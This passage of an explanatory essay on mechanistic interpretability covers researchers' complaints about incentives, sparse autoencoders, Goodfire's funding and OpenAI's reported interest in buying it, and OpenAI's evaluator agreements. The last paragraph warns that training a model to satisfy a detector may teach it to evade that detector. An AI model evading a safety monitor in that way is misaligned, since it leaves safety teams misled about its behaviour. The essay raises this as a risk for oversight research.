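Gao complains of a different incentive, which is that stricter tests bring researchers more work but no more credit. Nanda's team thinks researchers are too fond of elegant methods and warns that satisfying work is not necessarily important. Useful work can also be dull, such as building a linear probe that catches harmful requests.

Gao wants more credit for strict explanations with no immediate use, while Nanda's team wants evidence that new methods outperform simple ones. The field could act on both complaints, though they seem to conflict, by holding explanations to Gao's standard and tools to Nanda's.

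Dan Hendrycks blames deference for interpretability's years of dominance. When Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing so openly, since most people change course quietly. He also told safety researchers to reflect on their "genius worship culture", and named Chris Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the field's inner circle. He thought interpretability's disappointing results were entirely foreseeable, and had left it out of his own 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems.

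Mechanistic interpretability had prestige. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". But that respect may be deserved, and Hendrycks promotes a rival approach, representation engineering. Interpretability researchers also showed little sign of deference in October 2026. They were much less enthusiastic than people outside the field about new claims by Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original image-model research.

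Sparse autoencoders fit all of these complaints to some extent. Researchers could publish lower reconstruction errors without showing that the improvements were useful, the method was elegant, and a much-admired team had helped popularize it. The method was still worth trying, and Nanda's team scaled back its own work on it about two years after the first promising results.

### Size, employers and money

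No reliable public figures seem to exist for the number of interpretability researchers or their total funding. The closest to a total is Astral Codex Ten's "tens of millions of dollars", said of the enthusiasm that followed the early results of 2023. Much of the best-known research comes from small teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from Goodfire, nonprofits such as ARC, and universities. Lindsey's group, for example, had five people in 2025.

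In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the company's own release, PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) also gives $150 million in its text, despite its headline. This is more than the whole field's reported funding a few years earlier, but Goodfire will not spend all of it on research into how networks work, because it also planned to develop its product and expand its partnerships.

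The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times that valuation. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarises the report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (2026). OpenAI approached Goodfire several times over the summer, while investigating security incidents caused by its models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the discussions. A senior executive proposed a purchase or some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers decided that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The companies did not agree on a sale, and the reported price comes from unnamed sources.

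On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) attributes the move partly to political pressure after the summer's incidents. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, monitoring training runs and helping to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), writes that this looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire has a commercial reason to keep OpenAI happy, which is a bigger drawback for an evaluator than for a company hired to debug.

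### Which aim customers pay for

Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). Cammarata hopes to understand whole networks, so research with that aim can evidently attract a very rich buyer. But the contract OpenAI signed is for monitoring and debugging, which partial tools can provide.

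Goodfire's other commercial work has the same mixture. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente examined an AI model trained on chemical marks that help control genes, and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The customer needed to know what the model had learned about one disease, which requires real understanding, but only of a small part of the network. Selling to several developers also gives Goodfire a reason to prefer methods that work on more than one company's models.

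Commercial use therefore mostly favours partial tools, because customers can tell whether a model makes fewer mistakes but not whether someone has explained 60 or 70 per cent of it. Commercial money can still pay for deeper research, as it has for Cammarata's at Goodfire, but only as long as investors and managers expect that research to lead to something they can sell. Anthropic's change of priorities suggests that companies with an urgent need for tools may reduce such research even without pressure from customers.

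SVDaily reports that Goodfire has also developed ways to retrain a model by targeting particular parts of its inner workings. Customers have good reason to want this, especially if it makes a model more accurate. But training a model to satisfy a detector may teach it to evade the detector, as Yudkowsky warned. A customer who paid for fewer errors might never notice, but a safety team that later relied on the same detector could be badly misled.
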